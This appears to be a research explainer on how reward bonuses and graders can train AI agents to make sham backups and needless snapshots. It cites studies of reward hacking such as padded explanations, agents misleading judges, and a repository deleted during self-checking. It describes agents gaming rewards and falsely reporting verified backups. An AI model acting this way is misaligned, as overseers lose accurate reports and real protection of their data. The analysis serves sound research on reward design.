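This keeps every snapshot from the seven days before the newest one. The morning's copy would survive that night's cleanup, but not one that ran eight days later. The shop could also tag important snapshots and tell restic to keep them. Both methods use more storage. Cleanup also prevents new backups from finishing, because restic locks the backup store while it removes old data.

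### When a uniform habit is cheap insurance

A developer might reasonably accept these costs because agents misjudge which actions are harmless. The program `cat` normally just displays a file, but one extra symbol can make the command overwrite another:

```
cat new.csv
cat new.csv > customers.csv
```

An agent that takes a snapshot before every command does not have to tell harmless commands from harmful ones. In a hypothetical case, one in 1,000 seemingly harmless actions would cause a loss of 10, and a snapshot would prevent that loss 95% of the time. Taking a snapshot before every such action then prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 10 × 0.95 = 0.0095 per action. The habit is worthwhile if the burden of each snapshot is smaller than that, even though 999 of every 1,000 snapshots are unnecessary.

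DeltaBox supports this argument. It can skip the full checkpoint for a command that only reads data, provided every part of the command is on a list of known safe programs and sends no output to a file. If it cannot interpret a command, it takes the full checkpoint. Skipping makes some later restores slower, because DeltaBox must rerun the skipped commands. Dong, Du and colleagues therefore enable skipping only when the bottleneck is memory for snapshots rather than restore speed.

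The argument holds only if the snapshot would survive the loss and the system could restore it. DeltaBox's checkpoints cover files and running programs inside the agent's isolated workspace, but they cannot undo a change to a database elsewhere. The cleanup policy must not delete good snapshots to make room for routine ones, and nobody should have to review each snapshot by hand. It also helps if the harness takes the snapshots automatically, because the agent then earns no credit for them and has no reason to add more for appearances.

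The case for doing a dry run before every command is weaker, because a preview protects nothing unless something acts on its output. Evidence from other kinds of routine checking is mixed. Wang and colleagues tested a policy of checking every remembered fact on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. Compared with never checking, the policy cut the rate of harmful actions from 18.95% to 6.32%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed from 35.5% to 11%. Their own system, which checked selectively, had a harmful action rate of 7.89% and completed 28% of the tasks.

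*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) found that a short standing instruction to check the work raised average accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on a set of command-line tasks and raised cost by 8%. Having the harness reject the agent's first attempt to finish raised cost by 48% to 76% across those tasks and a set of software repairs. In one run, an agent with the standing instruction deleted a code repository to prepare for another test, which removed a script needed to deploy the code. The agent tried to rebuild the repository but still failed the task, which the same model passed without the instruction.

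## Why would a reward for precautions produce empty ones?

A bonus for making backups can teach an agent to make empty ones if the grader rewards them as much as real ones and they take less work. The strength of this incentive depends on how often data loss occurs in the training tasks and how heavily the reward penalises it. The argument for this effect is mostly arithmetic, because the relevant experiments concern similar behaviour, such as needless searches, rather than backups.

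### Why a bigger bonus does not help

Suppose a developer trains an agent on tasks like the invented shop's deletion of idle accounts. Finishing the task earns 1 point, and running a backup command before the deletion earns a bonus. The grader reads the command but does not open the file, so a genuine backup and a sham one earn the same bonus. Apart from the point for the task, an attempt with a backup scores on average

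b − c − q × L × (1 − p).

- b is the bonus.
- c is the cost of making the backup, in points. It might come from a penalty for long transcripts or from the risk of running out of time.
- q is the fraction of training attempts that lose data the shop needs.
- L is the penalty for a loss that the agent cannot reverse.
- p is the probability that the backup restores the data.

The genuine backup therefore scores higher than the sham one only if

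q × L × (p_genuine − p_sham) > c_genuine − c_sham.

An agent earns the same bonus for a sham backup as for a genuine one, so a developer who responds to sham backups by doubling the bonus does not make genuine ones any more attractive by comparison.

Suppose a genuine backup with a restore test lowers the reward by 0.05 and a sham backup lowers it by 0.01, a difference of 0.04. Let L be 1, so that an irreversible loss cancels the point for the task. If the genuine backup works 95% of the time and the sham 5% of the time, the condition becomes q × 0.9 > 0.04, so more than about 4.4% of attempts must lose data for the genuine backup to earn more. Developers often train agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a system that they discard after each attempt. If nothing in the sandbox is ever lost, q is 0 and the sham earns more than the genuine backup, whatever the bonus.

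With a bonus of 0.1, the average scores are:

| Attempts that lose data | No backup | Sham backup | Genuine backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.050 |
| 2% | −0.020 | 0.071 | 0.049 |
| 6% | −0.060 | 0.033 | 0.047 |
| 10% | −0.100 | −0.005 | 0.045 |

Without the bonus, the agent does best to make no backup when fewer than about 5.3% of attempts lose data, and a genuine backup when more do. With the bonus, it does best to make a sham backup below 4.4% and a genuine one above that rate. The bonus therefore produces additional genuine backups only between 4.4% and 5.3%. Below that range, it rewards empty files where the agent would otherwise do best to make no backup. Above it, a genuine backup is the best choice even without the bonus.

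A grader that only checks for a dump command also accepts a dump run with the wrong password, a dump without any rows and a dump saved to the same disk as the database. The bonus would do more good if the easiest command that satisfied the grader also made a sound backup. The agent would then choose between a genuine backup and none, and a bonus above 0.05 would make the genuine backup earn more reward even in a sandbox that never lost data.

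The penalty L matters as much as the frequency of losses. If one attempt in a thousand loses data, L must exceed about 44 for the genuine backup to score higher. A real company might well value its database at more than 44 routine tasks, but a reward limited to the range from 0 to 1 cannot include a penalty that large.

### When every snapshot earns the bonus

If the agent loses no points for extra commands, a genuine backup takes no more points than a sham, and even a small risk of loss favours the genuine one. But needless snapshots then carry no penalty either. If the grader gives a bonus b for each snapshot and the penalty for each is c, every needless one earns b − c, so the agent gains whenever the bonus exceeds the penalty. With a bonus of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.01, twelve needless snapshots earn 1.08 points, more than the shop's task itself.

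Yi and Song (2026) prove in *HarnessMDP* that a bonus for checking can make a useless check the best action. In their example, an agent can submit its work, which earns 1, or check it, which leads to a bad result and earns 0. The agent does better by checking if the bonus is above 1, because it gives up the reward for submitting. If an agent can take a snapshot and still finish the task, the bonus only has to exceed the reward lost by taking the snapshot.

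Developers of search agents have designed rewards with this problem in mind. *LexiHorizon* (2026) warns that an unconditional bonus for using tools could reward an agent simply for making more calls. Its own bonus stops growing after 30 calls and is zero if the final answer scores zero. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) found a similar weakness in a reward for covering the tool calls in a reference solution. Extra calls raise the chance of a match, so it adds a penalty for inefficiency. Removing that penalty lowered the combined score on three benchmarks by about 9 percentage points.

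Limiting the number of rewarded snapshots stops the agent from collecting bonuses indefinitely, but a sham backup can still earn the first one. Giving the bonus only when the task succeeds doesn't solve this either, because if nothing goes wrong, the task succeeds whether the backup is real or sham. It does help slightly when data is lost, because an agent with a sham backup then loses the bonus as well as the point for the task. In the shop's case, this lowers the required rate of loss from 4.4% to 4.0%.

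Bonuses for intermediate steps have harmed performance in simpler settings. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write extra rewards for agents moving around small grid worlds. In a world where the agent had to avoid lava, its success rate fell from 64.4% without the extra rewards to 38.2% with them, though results varied widely between training runs. Extra rewards can also help greatly when they lead the agent toward the goal. In a larger world with a locked door, rewards the language model had revised after seeing the training results raised success from 2.3% to 97.6%. Wang, Tang and colleagues warn that even a bonus given only once can change which course of action the agent prefers, and that one given at every step can encourage longer attempts.

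*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a closer parallel, in which a language model learned to search for answers. The model earned points for correct answers, and also for grounding answers in sources, keeping costs down and avoiding redundant searches. The total score looked good and the secondary measures improved, but the share of exactly correct answers fell.

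### What a group of eight attempts teaches

A common training method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, gives each attempt an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes the outputs of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

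Suppose the agent attempts the shop's task eight times, always finishes it, and earns a bonus of 0.1 for any backup. The advantages depend on what else differs between the attempts:

| Group of eight attempts | Genuine backup | Sham backup | No backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 genuine, 3 sham, 2 without a backup; backups cost nothing | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 genuine, 4 sham; backups cost nothing | 0 | 0 | None in group |
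| 4 genuine, 4 sham; they cost 0.05 and 0.01 | −1 | +1 | None in group |
| The same, but one sham fails after a data loss | +0.32 | +0.45 for three, −2.64 for one | None in group |

In the first group, training encourages genuine and sham backups equally. In the second, every attempt earns 1.1, so no attempt has an advantage and the rewards don't change the model. *ExTra* (2026) proves that this happens whenever every attempt in a group earns the same reward. If training also penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, only that penalty still has an effect.

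Groups like the second become more common as the agent picks up the habit. Once 95% of attempts contain a backup command, about 66% of groups of eight contain only such attempts, so the bonus no longer has any effect in them. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a run in which 85% of groups gave no learning signal at the worst point, in that case because nearly all the answers were wrong. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that standard charts of loss and accuracy can look stable while this happens.

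In the third group, the genuine backups earn 1.05 and the shams earn 1.09. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that 0.04 difference into advantages of −1 for the genuine backups and +1 for the shams, the same as if half the attempts had failed the task and half had finished it. In the fourth group, one attempt loses data that its sham backup cannot restore. That attempt gets a strongly negative advantage, but the three other shams still get a larger positive advantage than the genuine backups.

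Losses therefore have to be much more common before this form of GRPO favours real backups. The four shams have a combined advantage of +4 in the group without a loss and about −1.3 in the group with one. If the group is evenly split and losses occur independently across attempts, training favours shams on average until about 27% of attempts lose data. Verma's sample code makes the division by the standard deviation optional, and without it the threshold returns to 4.4%.

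Training also can't reinforce a genuine backup that the agent never makes. If the agent makes one in 1% of its attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts will include one. In the other groups, training can't favor a genuine backup over a sham, even on tasks where the genuine one would score higher.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO for process rewards, in which each step's credit is the sum of the normalised scores of all later steps. A needless snapshot with an above-average score therefore adds to the credit of everything the agent did before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites research that identified such sums as a primary cause of reward hacking with process rewards and found that using the lowest future score instead reduced the problem substantially. With that rule, an extra snapshot can't raise an attempt's credit, but a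 sham backup still passes if the grader scores it highly.

### A bonus that repetition cannot exploit

Researchers met the problem of repeated bonuses long before language models. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their account of an early failure. They rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point.

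In Klassen's simplified version, each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still loses 1. The bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forward and comes back, so it does better by circling than by reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without this problem. The designer gives every state of the task a number, its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

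F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

- F is the extra reward for a step.
- s and s′ are the states before and after the step.
- Φ is the potential.
- γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

For the bicycle, a move forward now adds 3 points and a move back subtracts 3, so riding in a circle gains nothing extra. For the shop, the designer could set the potential to 0.1 while a backup of the current data exists and to 0 otherwise. With γ equal to 1, an agent that takes two snapshots of the same data then receives:

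- 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 for the first snapshot;
- 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 for the second;
- 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 at the end of the task.

The last shaping reward cancels the bonus for the first snapshot. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that in a task of finite length, the potential of every final state must be zero, or the guarantee fails. If a designer leaves the potential at 0.1 when the task ends, the agent keeps an ordinary one-time bonus, which it can earn with a sham backup.

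The guarantee follows from adding up the payments. Each state's potential is added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, so all the intermediate terms cancel:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The final potential, Φ(s_T), is zero, so the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The extra reward changes every course of action's score by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse course of action score highest, unless the designer knows more about the task.

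For the same reason, this method cannot teach an agent to take precautions that don't increase the underlying reward. If only 2% of attempts at the shop's tasks lose data, skipping the backup is the best choice under the outcome reward, and it remains the best choice after the designer adds potential-based rewards. The method removes the gain from sham backups, but also the bonus for genuine ones.

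A potential-based reward can still help an agent learn faster. If 10% of attempts lose data, a genuine backup is already the best choice, but an agent that rarely makes one could take a long time to discover this. The reward is immediate, so it can draw the agent toward backups sooner without changing its goal. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such rewards have the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different estimates of how good each action is.

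Even that benefit disappears in the version of GRPO that scores only complete attempts. All eight attempts start from the same state, so they all receive the same total extra reward, and subtracting the group average removes it.

A developer who wants more caution than the outcome reward favours must therefore change which course of action is best. The developer can make data losses more frequent or more heavily penalised in training, or give a bonus without the guarantee. Such a bonus works only as well as the grader can recognise a genuine backup.

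### Other ways empty precautions can arise

An agent may also make sham backups because it learned from examples that looked careful. Before reinforcement learning, developers often use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example transcripts. This training makes the words in a transcript more probable whether or not the backup it describes would have worked, so a model can learn to write "I have verified the backup" without learning to test whether the backup can be restored.

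Research on a different habit shows how easily one might blame the wrong stage of training. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted how many factual questions language models left unanswered. A 14-billion-parameter model left 1,136 unanswered, a version fine-tuned on examples of reasoning left 102, and one trained with reinforcement learning left 103. Accuracy on the questions that all three attempted did not improve. Imitation alone had the same effect as reinforcement learning, but someone who compared only the first and last models might have concluded that the reward caused the model to guess.

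The results for a larger pair of models in the same research are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, and DeepSeek-R1, trained with reinforcement learning, left 81. But Verma notes that R1's training alternated between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

Copying the pattern of careful work can also make results worse. Yi and Song trained a controller that chose an agent's next type of action, such as checking, revising or submitting. When the controller only imitated recorded runs, accuracy fell in five of eight settings, rose in two and stayed the same in one. Requiring a check before every submission had little effect, changing accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.3 percentage points.

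Yi and Song also trained a controller using only the final scores, with no bonus for checks. It almost never checked before training, but afterwards it checked in 5.6% to 17.8% of runs, depending on the setting. Accuracy rose by 10 to 18.2 points in three settings. This suggests that rewarding outcomes can teach a controller to check where checks affect the outcome. The 10-point gain, on coding tasks, is weaker evidence because the scores for those tasks included credit for testing and checking.

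Empty precautions may also come from instructions. A system prompt is the standing text that a developer places before a user's request. If it tells an agent to back up the database before any change, the agent may run a dump command without checking that the backup works. It may also take a snapshot before a harmless change because the instruction makes no exception. Neither behavior requires a reward for backups in training, although any earlier training in following instructions will affect how literally the agent complies. Instructions can also produce useful precautions. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a short instruction to check work raised accuracy.

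Or the agent may not know how to verify a backup, or may lack permission to create a test database. Such an agent makes a poor backup even when a good one would earn a higher reward.

### What removing the bonus would reveal

Simply turning off the bonus is a weak test of where sham backups come from. The model doesn't change until training resumes, and even then the habit may last. If all eight attempts in a group contain the same sham backup and earn the same reward, GRPO won't discourage it. If backups lower the reward, further training will discourage shams wherever they came from. In a sandbox that never loses data, it will also discourage genuine backups, and more strongly because they lower the reward more.

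A better test would start with two copies of the same model and train one with the bonus and one without it, keeping the tasks and instructions the same. The possible origins predict different results:

| Origin of sham backups | Predicted result without the bonus | What else should reduce sham backups |
|---|---|---|
| The bonus | Shams become common only in the copy trained with the bonus | More frequent or more costly data losses in training |
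| Imitation | Shams are present before reinforcement learning and start at the same rate in both copies | Examples that include working restore tests |
| System prompt | Shams are about as common in both copies | Changing the instruction, with no retraining |
| Not knowing how to verify | About the same share of backups fail in both copies | Teaching the agent to run restore tests, or giving it the tools and permissions |

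The tester would need to measure the number of shams per task as well as their share of all backups. A bonus might lead an unskilled agent to make twice as many backups, with the same share failing. The number of shams would then double too, although each one would have failed because the agent lacked skill.

The tester could also ask each copy directly to make a backup, restore it and compare the result with the original. An agent that does this on request but makes sham backups during ordinary tasks has the skill, so the cause must lie in its incentives, examples or instructions. If an agent fails even when asked directly and given the necessary tools and permissions, changing the bonus alone is unlikely to help.

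These causes can also combine. An agent might make its first empty backup because of a poor example or a lack of skill, and a bonus might then turn it into a habit. Without the bonus, training would tend to discourage the mistake slightly, because running the command uses resources.

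## Why do graders credit the look of caution?

Graders credit the look of caution because most of them score the record of a precaution, and a useless backup can leave the same record as a good one. A grader usually reads the transcript, sometimes reads the files the agent leaves behind, and almost never tries to restore the backup. The experiments on how such graders fail cover explanations, chat answers and office tasks, so they apply to backups only by analogy.

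### What the grader has to go on

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists what the grading programs for several standard agent tests receive. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the program gets the messages and the database before and after the agent's work. On SWE-bench Verified, which covers software repairs, it gets the repaired code and runs tests on it. On Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line tasks, it gets only the final files, so it would have to infer from them whether a backup came before or after a deletion.

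A language model that reads only the transcript has the opposite problem. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that files, database records and the results of running programs often lie outside the text a judge receives, so an attempt can look complete and still contradict the state of the system. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the applications' state agreed with human graders on 113 of 120 attempts at computer tasks, while a language model that picked out the important steps and looked at their screenshots agreed on 95. Mistakes in these tasks can be tiny on screen, as when someone types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two.

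### One line of a rubric

A rubric for the online shop's deletion task might include this line:

```
Took a backup before deleting data: yes (1 point) or no (0 points)
```

The agent that ran its dump with the wrong password can get the point. The line leaves almost every condition for a useful backup unchecked, and neither the transcript nor the file is enough to check them all:

| Condition | What the transcript shows | What the backup file shows |
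|---|---|---|
| The copy exists | Often, if the agent lists the file | Yes |
| It is complete | Some gaps, such as a `--schema-only` option | Missing tables or rows, if the grader knows what to expect |
| It is uncorrupted | Only errors that a command reported | Some damage |
| It is recent enough | When the command ran | Usually the date of the newest records |
| It would survive the loss | The path, but often not which disk it is on | Nothing |
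| The agent cannot delete it | Rarely anything | Nothing |
| Someone can restore it in time | Nothing, unless the agent tried | Nothing about the time or the passphrase |

Developers do train agents with checks of this kind. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) rewards agents for meeting lists of safety criteria, and one of its templates, `must_call_tool`, checks whether the agent called a required tool. The method works well on the risks it targets. For Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, it cut the average risk score on four safety tests from 52.7% to 15.9%, while accuracy at calling tools fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. Three of the four tests concern malicious requests or planted instructions, where the agent usually fails by making a call at all. With backups, the agent can call the right command and still save nothing. The method also checks the arguments of calls, which could catch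 a backup saved to the wrong disk but not an empty one.

A developer might try to fix the rubric line by asking for more, such as "took a complete backup, stored it separately and tested it before deleting data". But a language model applying that line can still be too generous. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and science questions, with a language model awarding points from a rubric. They then collected 53,447 cases where it had awarded a point that three stronger models all rejected. The errors fell into three groups of similar size, and each has an obvious equivalent for backups:

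- In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of what the criterion required. It might give the point for a backup that the agent never tested.
- In 34.6%, it treated something missing as if it were there. It might infer from the dump command that the agent had checked the file.
- In 29.4%, it accepted something on the right topic that did not meet the exact requirement. It might count a copy of a settings file as a backup of the database.

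### Graders that read the files

Graders that open the agent's files also have weaknesses. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used language models to produce the 32,112 computer tasks in *CUA-Gym* and their grading programs. For each task, one agent built the starting state and a correctly finished state. A second agent wrote the grading program without access to the first agent's scripts. The program had to score the starting state 0 and the finished state 1.

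If the task were to make a backup, a program that only checked whether the file exists would pass that test, because the file is missing at the start and present at the end. Wang, Lu and colleagues therefore also scan each program for forbidden patterns, including "bare existence scoring", which awards points for a file's existence without checking its contents. The ban helps, but it doesn't set a standard for how thorough the check must be. A program could comply by checking only that the file begins with PostgreSQL's usual heading, and a dump with no rows would still pass.

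Another rule forbids the grading program from launching other programs, because those programs' results are hard to reproduce and easy to fake. The rule is sensible for spreadsheets, but it would also stop a grader from running `pg_restore` to check whether a database dump works. Wang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a grader that checks only the final state cannot distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of steps that ends in the same state.

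In Veritas, a system that writes grading programs automatically, a comparison of the state before and after overrides the transcript whenever it can settle a requirement, because the transcript is "the evidence a candidate can most easily fake". If none of the available evidence can settle a requirement, the program must declare it unchecked instead of inventing a test. A grader with only the shop's local files would therefore have to leave an offsite backup unchecked, and could not give credit for it on the agent's word.

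When Veritas and similar systems did produce a working grader, it mostly erred by rejecting correct work. Whether a grader tends to reject correct work or accept incorrect work matters for training.

### Seven flawed graders and an exact one

The best evidence on this comes from *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026). When a reward rises, researchers normally cannot tell how much of the rise is real, because nobody knows the true score of each attempt. Arunkumar and colleagues built a task where a program can compute that score exactly.

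The task uses access policies, lists of rules that allow or block an agent's tool calls. Each call has ten features, such as the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains credentials, which can combine in 124,416 ways. A language model reads the policy, the call and the decision, then explains the decision in two to four sentences.

Suppose a policy blocks every message that sends credentials to a public website. Those two features are a sufficient reason for blocking a call, because it stays blocked whatever the other eight are. A program can find every minimal sufficient reason, meaning one from which no feature can be dropped, by trying all the combinations. The true score is then

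2PR ÷ (P + R),

with small deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

- P, or precision, is the fraction of the cited features that belong to any minimal sufficient reason.
- R, or recall, is the fraction of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites, using whichever reason it matches best.

The experiment damaged this exact grader in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each damaged version for 150 steps. The exact grader also scored every attempt, but its scores did not affect the training. Before training, the model averaged 0.731 on policies it had not seen.

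Arunkumar and colleagues also tested each damaged grader in advance on texts with known true scores. They measured its selection error, or how often it gave the worse of two texts the higher score, counting a tie as half an error. They called a grader optimistic if its scores were too high on average and pessimistic if they were too low.

| Grader used in training | Selection error | Average scores | True score after training (one or two runs) |
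|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | Correct | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency: are the cited features enough to fix the decision? | 0.209 | Too high | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only: P does not count | 0.193 | Too high | 0.692 |
| Outcome only: does the text state the right decision? | 0.453 | Too high | 0.714 |
| Random errors about 15% of features | 0.192 | Too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | Too low | 0.875, 0.840 |
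| Similar features treated as the same | 0.036 | Slightly high | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | Too low | 0.865 |

The sufficiency grader did the most harm. In the first run, its score was 0.940 at the end of training, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, including all three that mattered, so the sufficiency grader gave it 1.00. The explanation's precision was only 3 ÷ 8, or 0.375, and its true score was 0.55. Explanations got slightly shorter over the run even as they cited more features, so a developer watching only for long answers would have missed the problem.

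The outcome-only grader failed because nearly every attempt stated the right decision and scored 1. As a result, 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from.

The outdated policy's scores were often wrong, but this did little harm because training depends mainly on the ranking, and the policy usually still ranked the better explanation higher.

For the same amount of ranking error, optimistic graders did more damage. Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the true score lost compared with training on the exact grader, and fit it with

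damage ≈ β × s × u.

Here s is the selection error, u is the fraction of steps that gave a learning signal, and β is 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the first sufficiency run, u was 0.547, so the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or about 0.21, close to the actual damage of 0.20. β is probably higher for optimistic graders because they give the model something easy to aim for, such as citing everything, whereas pessimistic graders mostly waste part of the training by marking good work down.

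### What replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote their training code for a different machine-learning framework and repeated the experiment with two small models. The sufficiency grader did some damage in all ten new runs, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. The model cited more features in every run. Optimistic graders again did more damage for the same ranking error, but the size of the difference was too uncertain to be informative.

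The damage averaged 0.218 in the original runs but ranged from only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. Differences in numerical precision and in how much of the model the training adjusted did not explain the gap. The model's starting skill affected the damage. One model was barely affected when it started at 0.672, but lost 0.087 after extra preparation had raised its starting score to 0.764. If this holds more widely, more capable agents might exploit a flawed grader more readily, but that remains uncertain because the experiment included no model above 4 billion parameters.

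The padding also persisted when the models explained decisions under real public policies. The model trained on the sufficiency grader still cited nearly every feature, and it got the highest combined score of any model tested, though not by a statistically significant margin. On those policies, the padding showed up only in the separate figures for precision and recall, even though the scoring formula penalises irrelevant reasons.

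The model trained with the language-model judge ended at 0.865, level with the average of 0.871 for the exact grader. This judge only identified which features an explanation cited, and the exact program then worked out whether they mattered. For backups, the equivalent would be a judge that reads a transcript and lists the backups the agent made, while a separate program tests each one. The result supports using a language model to read text accurately, but it comes from a single run and does not show that such a judge can recognise a sham backup.

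### How far padding resembles needless precautions

Padding worked because an extra reason could never lower the sufficiency score. Similarly, extra snapshots can't lower an agent's reward if its grader checks only whether it took enough precautions.

A developer could measure the selection error of a backup grader in the same way. Take four invented attempts at the shop's deletion. The first makes a working backup, the second makes an empty file, the third makes an empty file and five snapshots of a scratch folder, and the fourth makes no backup. Only the first could restore the customer records, so a good grader would score it above each of the others. A grader that gives a point for every backup or snapshot scores the first the same as the second, below the third, and above the fourth. Its selection error is (0.5 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3, or 0.5, which is no better than choosing at random.

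Arunkumar and colleagues recommend penalizing irrelevant reasons. A grader could apply the same idea to snapshots by scoring the fraction taken before an action that could do damage.

However, a padded explanation still contains the real reasons. Padding it is like making a good backup and then adding needless snapshots, so we can learn little from it about an agent whose only backup is empty. The outcome-only grader is closer to that case, because it gives full marks whatever the reasons are. Snapshots also take time and storage and can push older ones out of the backup store, while citing another feature takes only a few words. A program can compute exactly which features affect a policy's decision, but whether a snapshot was needless depends on what might have gone wrong.

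### When an agent learns to mislead the judge

Padding exploits something the grader ignores, but an agent can also learn to write text that makes a language model judge wrongly. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a simulated smartphone with apps such as email and a calendar. The grader compares each change the agent makes with a reference list. Details such as an email's ID must match exactly, and a language model judges free text.

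An agent trained with this grader as its reward learned to exploit a weakness in search tasks, where the only change that counts is the final message to the user. It filled the message with increasingly complicated material that contained no answer, and the grader accepted it. Adding a check on the message's style stopped this, but such a check would be less useful against an agent that falsely reports a backup, because "I backed up the database first" is an ordinary sentence.

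Froger and colleagues also compared their grader with a language model that received the agent's actions and the grading criteria and decided by itself. On 450 attempts that people had labelled, 47% of those the language model passed were failures. The full grader reduced this to 1% by breaking the judgement into small comparisons with a known answer and using the same language model only for free text.

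The full grader also requires the agent to use each tool that changes something exactly as often as it appears in the reference list. An agent that padded its work with snapshots would therefore fail, but so would one that made a good backup that wasn't on the list.

### Testing a judge before and during training

A developer can look for a judge's weaknesses before an agent finds them. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for doing this with judges that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They applied it to Jev, a commercial model that estimated the probability that a chat answer was harmful. Such a judge often sends only its uncertain cases to a stronger judge, so the stronger judge never reviews harmful answers that the first confidently rates as harmless.

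The procedure has four stages:

1. Before training, fix the wording of the judge's question, and choose a confidence threshold above which at least 95% of its verdicts are correct on a small labelled sample.
2. Test the judge on answers that people have labelled, to see which way it errs. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers and never confidently flagged a harmless one.
3. Train a model with the judge, and track both the share of harmful answers that it confidently passes and how common they are among all answers. Two other judges, which play no part in the reward, identify the harmful ones.
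4. Have people check a sample of answers from the end of training.

The developer repeats the tests on labelled answers and the training runs for a new version of the judge, and repeats all four stages for a different judge.

The two measures in the third stage can move in opposite directions. Suppose that 20 of 100 attempts early in training contain a sham backup, and the judge passes 5 of them. Later, only 4 attempts contain one, and the judge passes 3. The share of shams that get past the judge has risen from 25% to 75%, but the number has fallen from 5 to 3. Training has reduced the problem, and the remaining shams are mostly ones the judge cannot detect.

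Lee and colleagues found this pattern in most of their runs with Jev's probability as the reward. In the main run, confidently passed harm fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. When they turned the same probability into a reward of 0 or 1, passed harm rose in two runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Both resulting models still did better than the original on a standard safety test, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem. Rubric lines that award either one point or none, like the one about the shop's backup, may carry the same risk.

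Using a stronger judge did little to catch the confident mistakes. Human checkers labelled ten of the confidently passed answers as harmful, and the most capable models tested caught at most one of them. Ten is a small sample, and the two checkers often disagreed about what counted as harmful. The last stage could be more decisive for backups, because restoring each sampled backup would show whether the data comes back.

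### Would better judges be enough?

Better judges reduce the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with a weak judge and a strong one, and checked the points each judge had newly awarded since the previous checkpoint. On medical questions, three independent models unanimously rejected 39% of the weak judge's new points early in training and 65% at the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

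But the strong judge could not make up for gaps in the rubric. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The gains came mostly on criteria that rewarded the presence of something, and accuracy and conciseness declined. A rubric that rewards the presence of a backup encourages the same result.

The transcript sometimes contains enough for a judge to tell that a precaution protected nothing. It can show that a preview listed this year's invoices and the agent deleted them anyway, that an agent took a snapshot before a command that only reads a table, or that a login failed with an error message. A more careful judge would catch more of these cases.

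If two backups leave identical transcripts, a judge that sees only the transcripts can't tell them apart. It can only estimate how often such backups work. If 90% of the backups behind a given kind of transcript can be restored, a perfect judge would score each of them 0.9, including the ones that fail. Training could then make that estimate too high. If the agent finds an easier way to produce the same transcript with a worse backup, the judge will keep giving 0.9 even though fewer of the backups work.

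An imperfect grader can still improve the incentive. In the earlier shop example, the bonus is worth 0.1, and making a genuine backup reduces the reward by 0.04 more than making a sham. Genuine backups therefore earn more, even in a sandbox that never loses data, if the grader credits them over 40 percentage points more often than shams. A judge could reach that margin from transcripts alone if most shams left visible signs, such as error messages. But training would then favour shams that leave none, and the margin would shrink. Checking the data itself keeps the margin wide, because the most reliable way for an agent to pass a restore test is to make a backup that restores.

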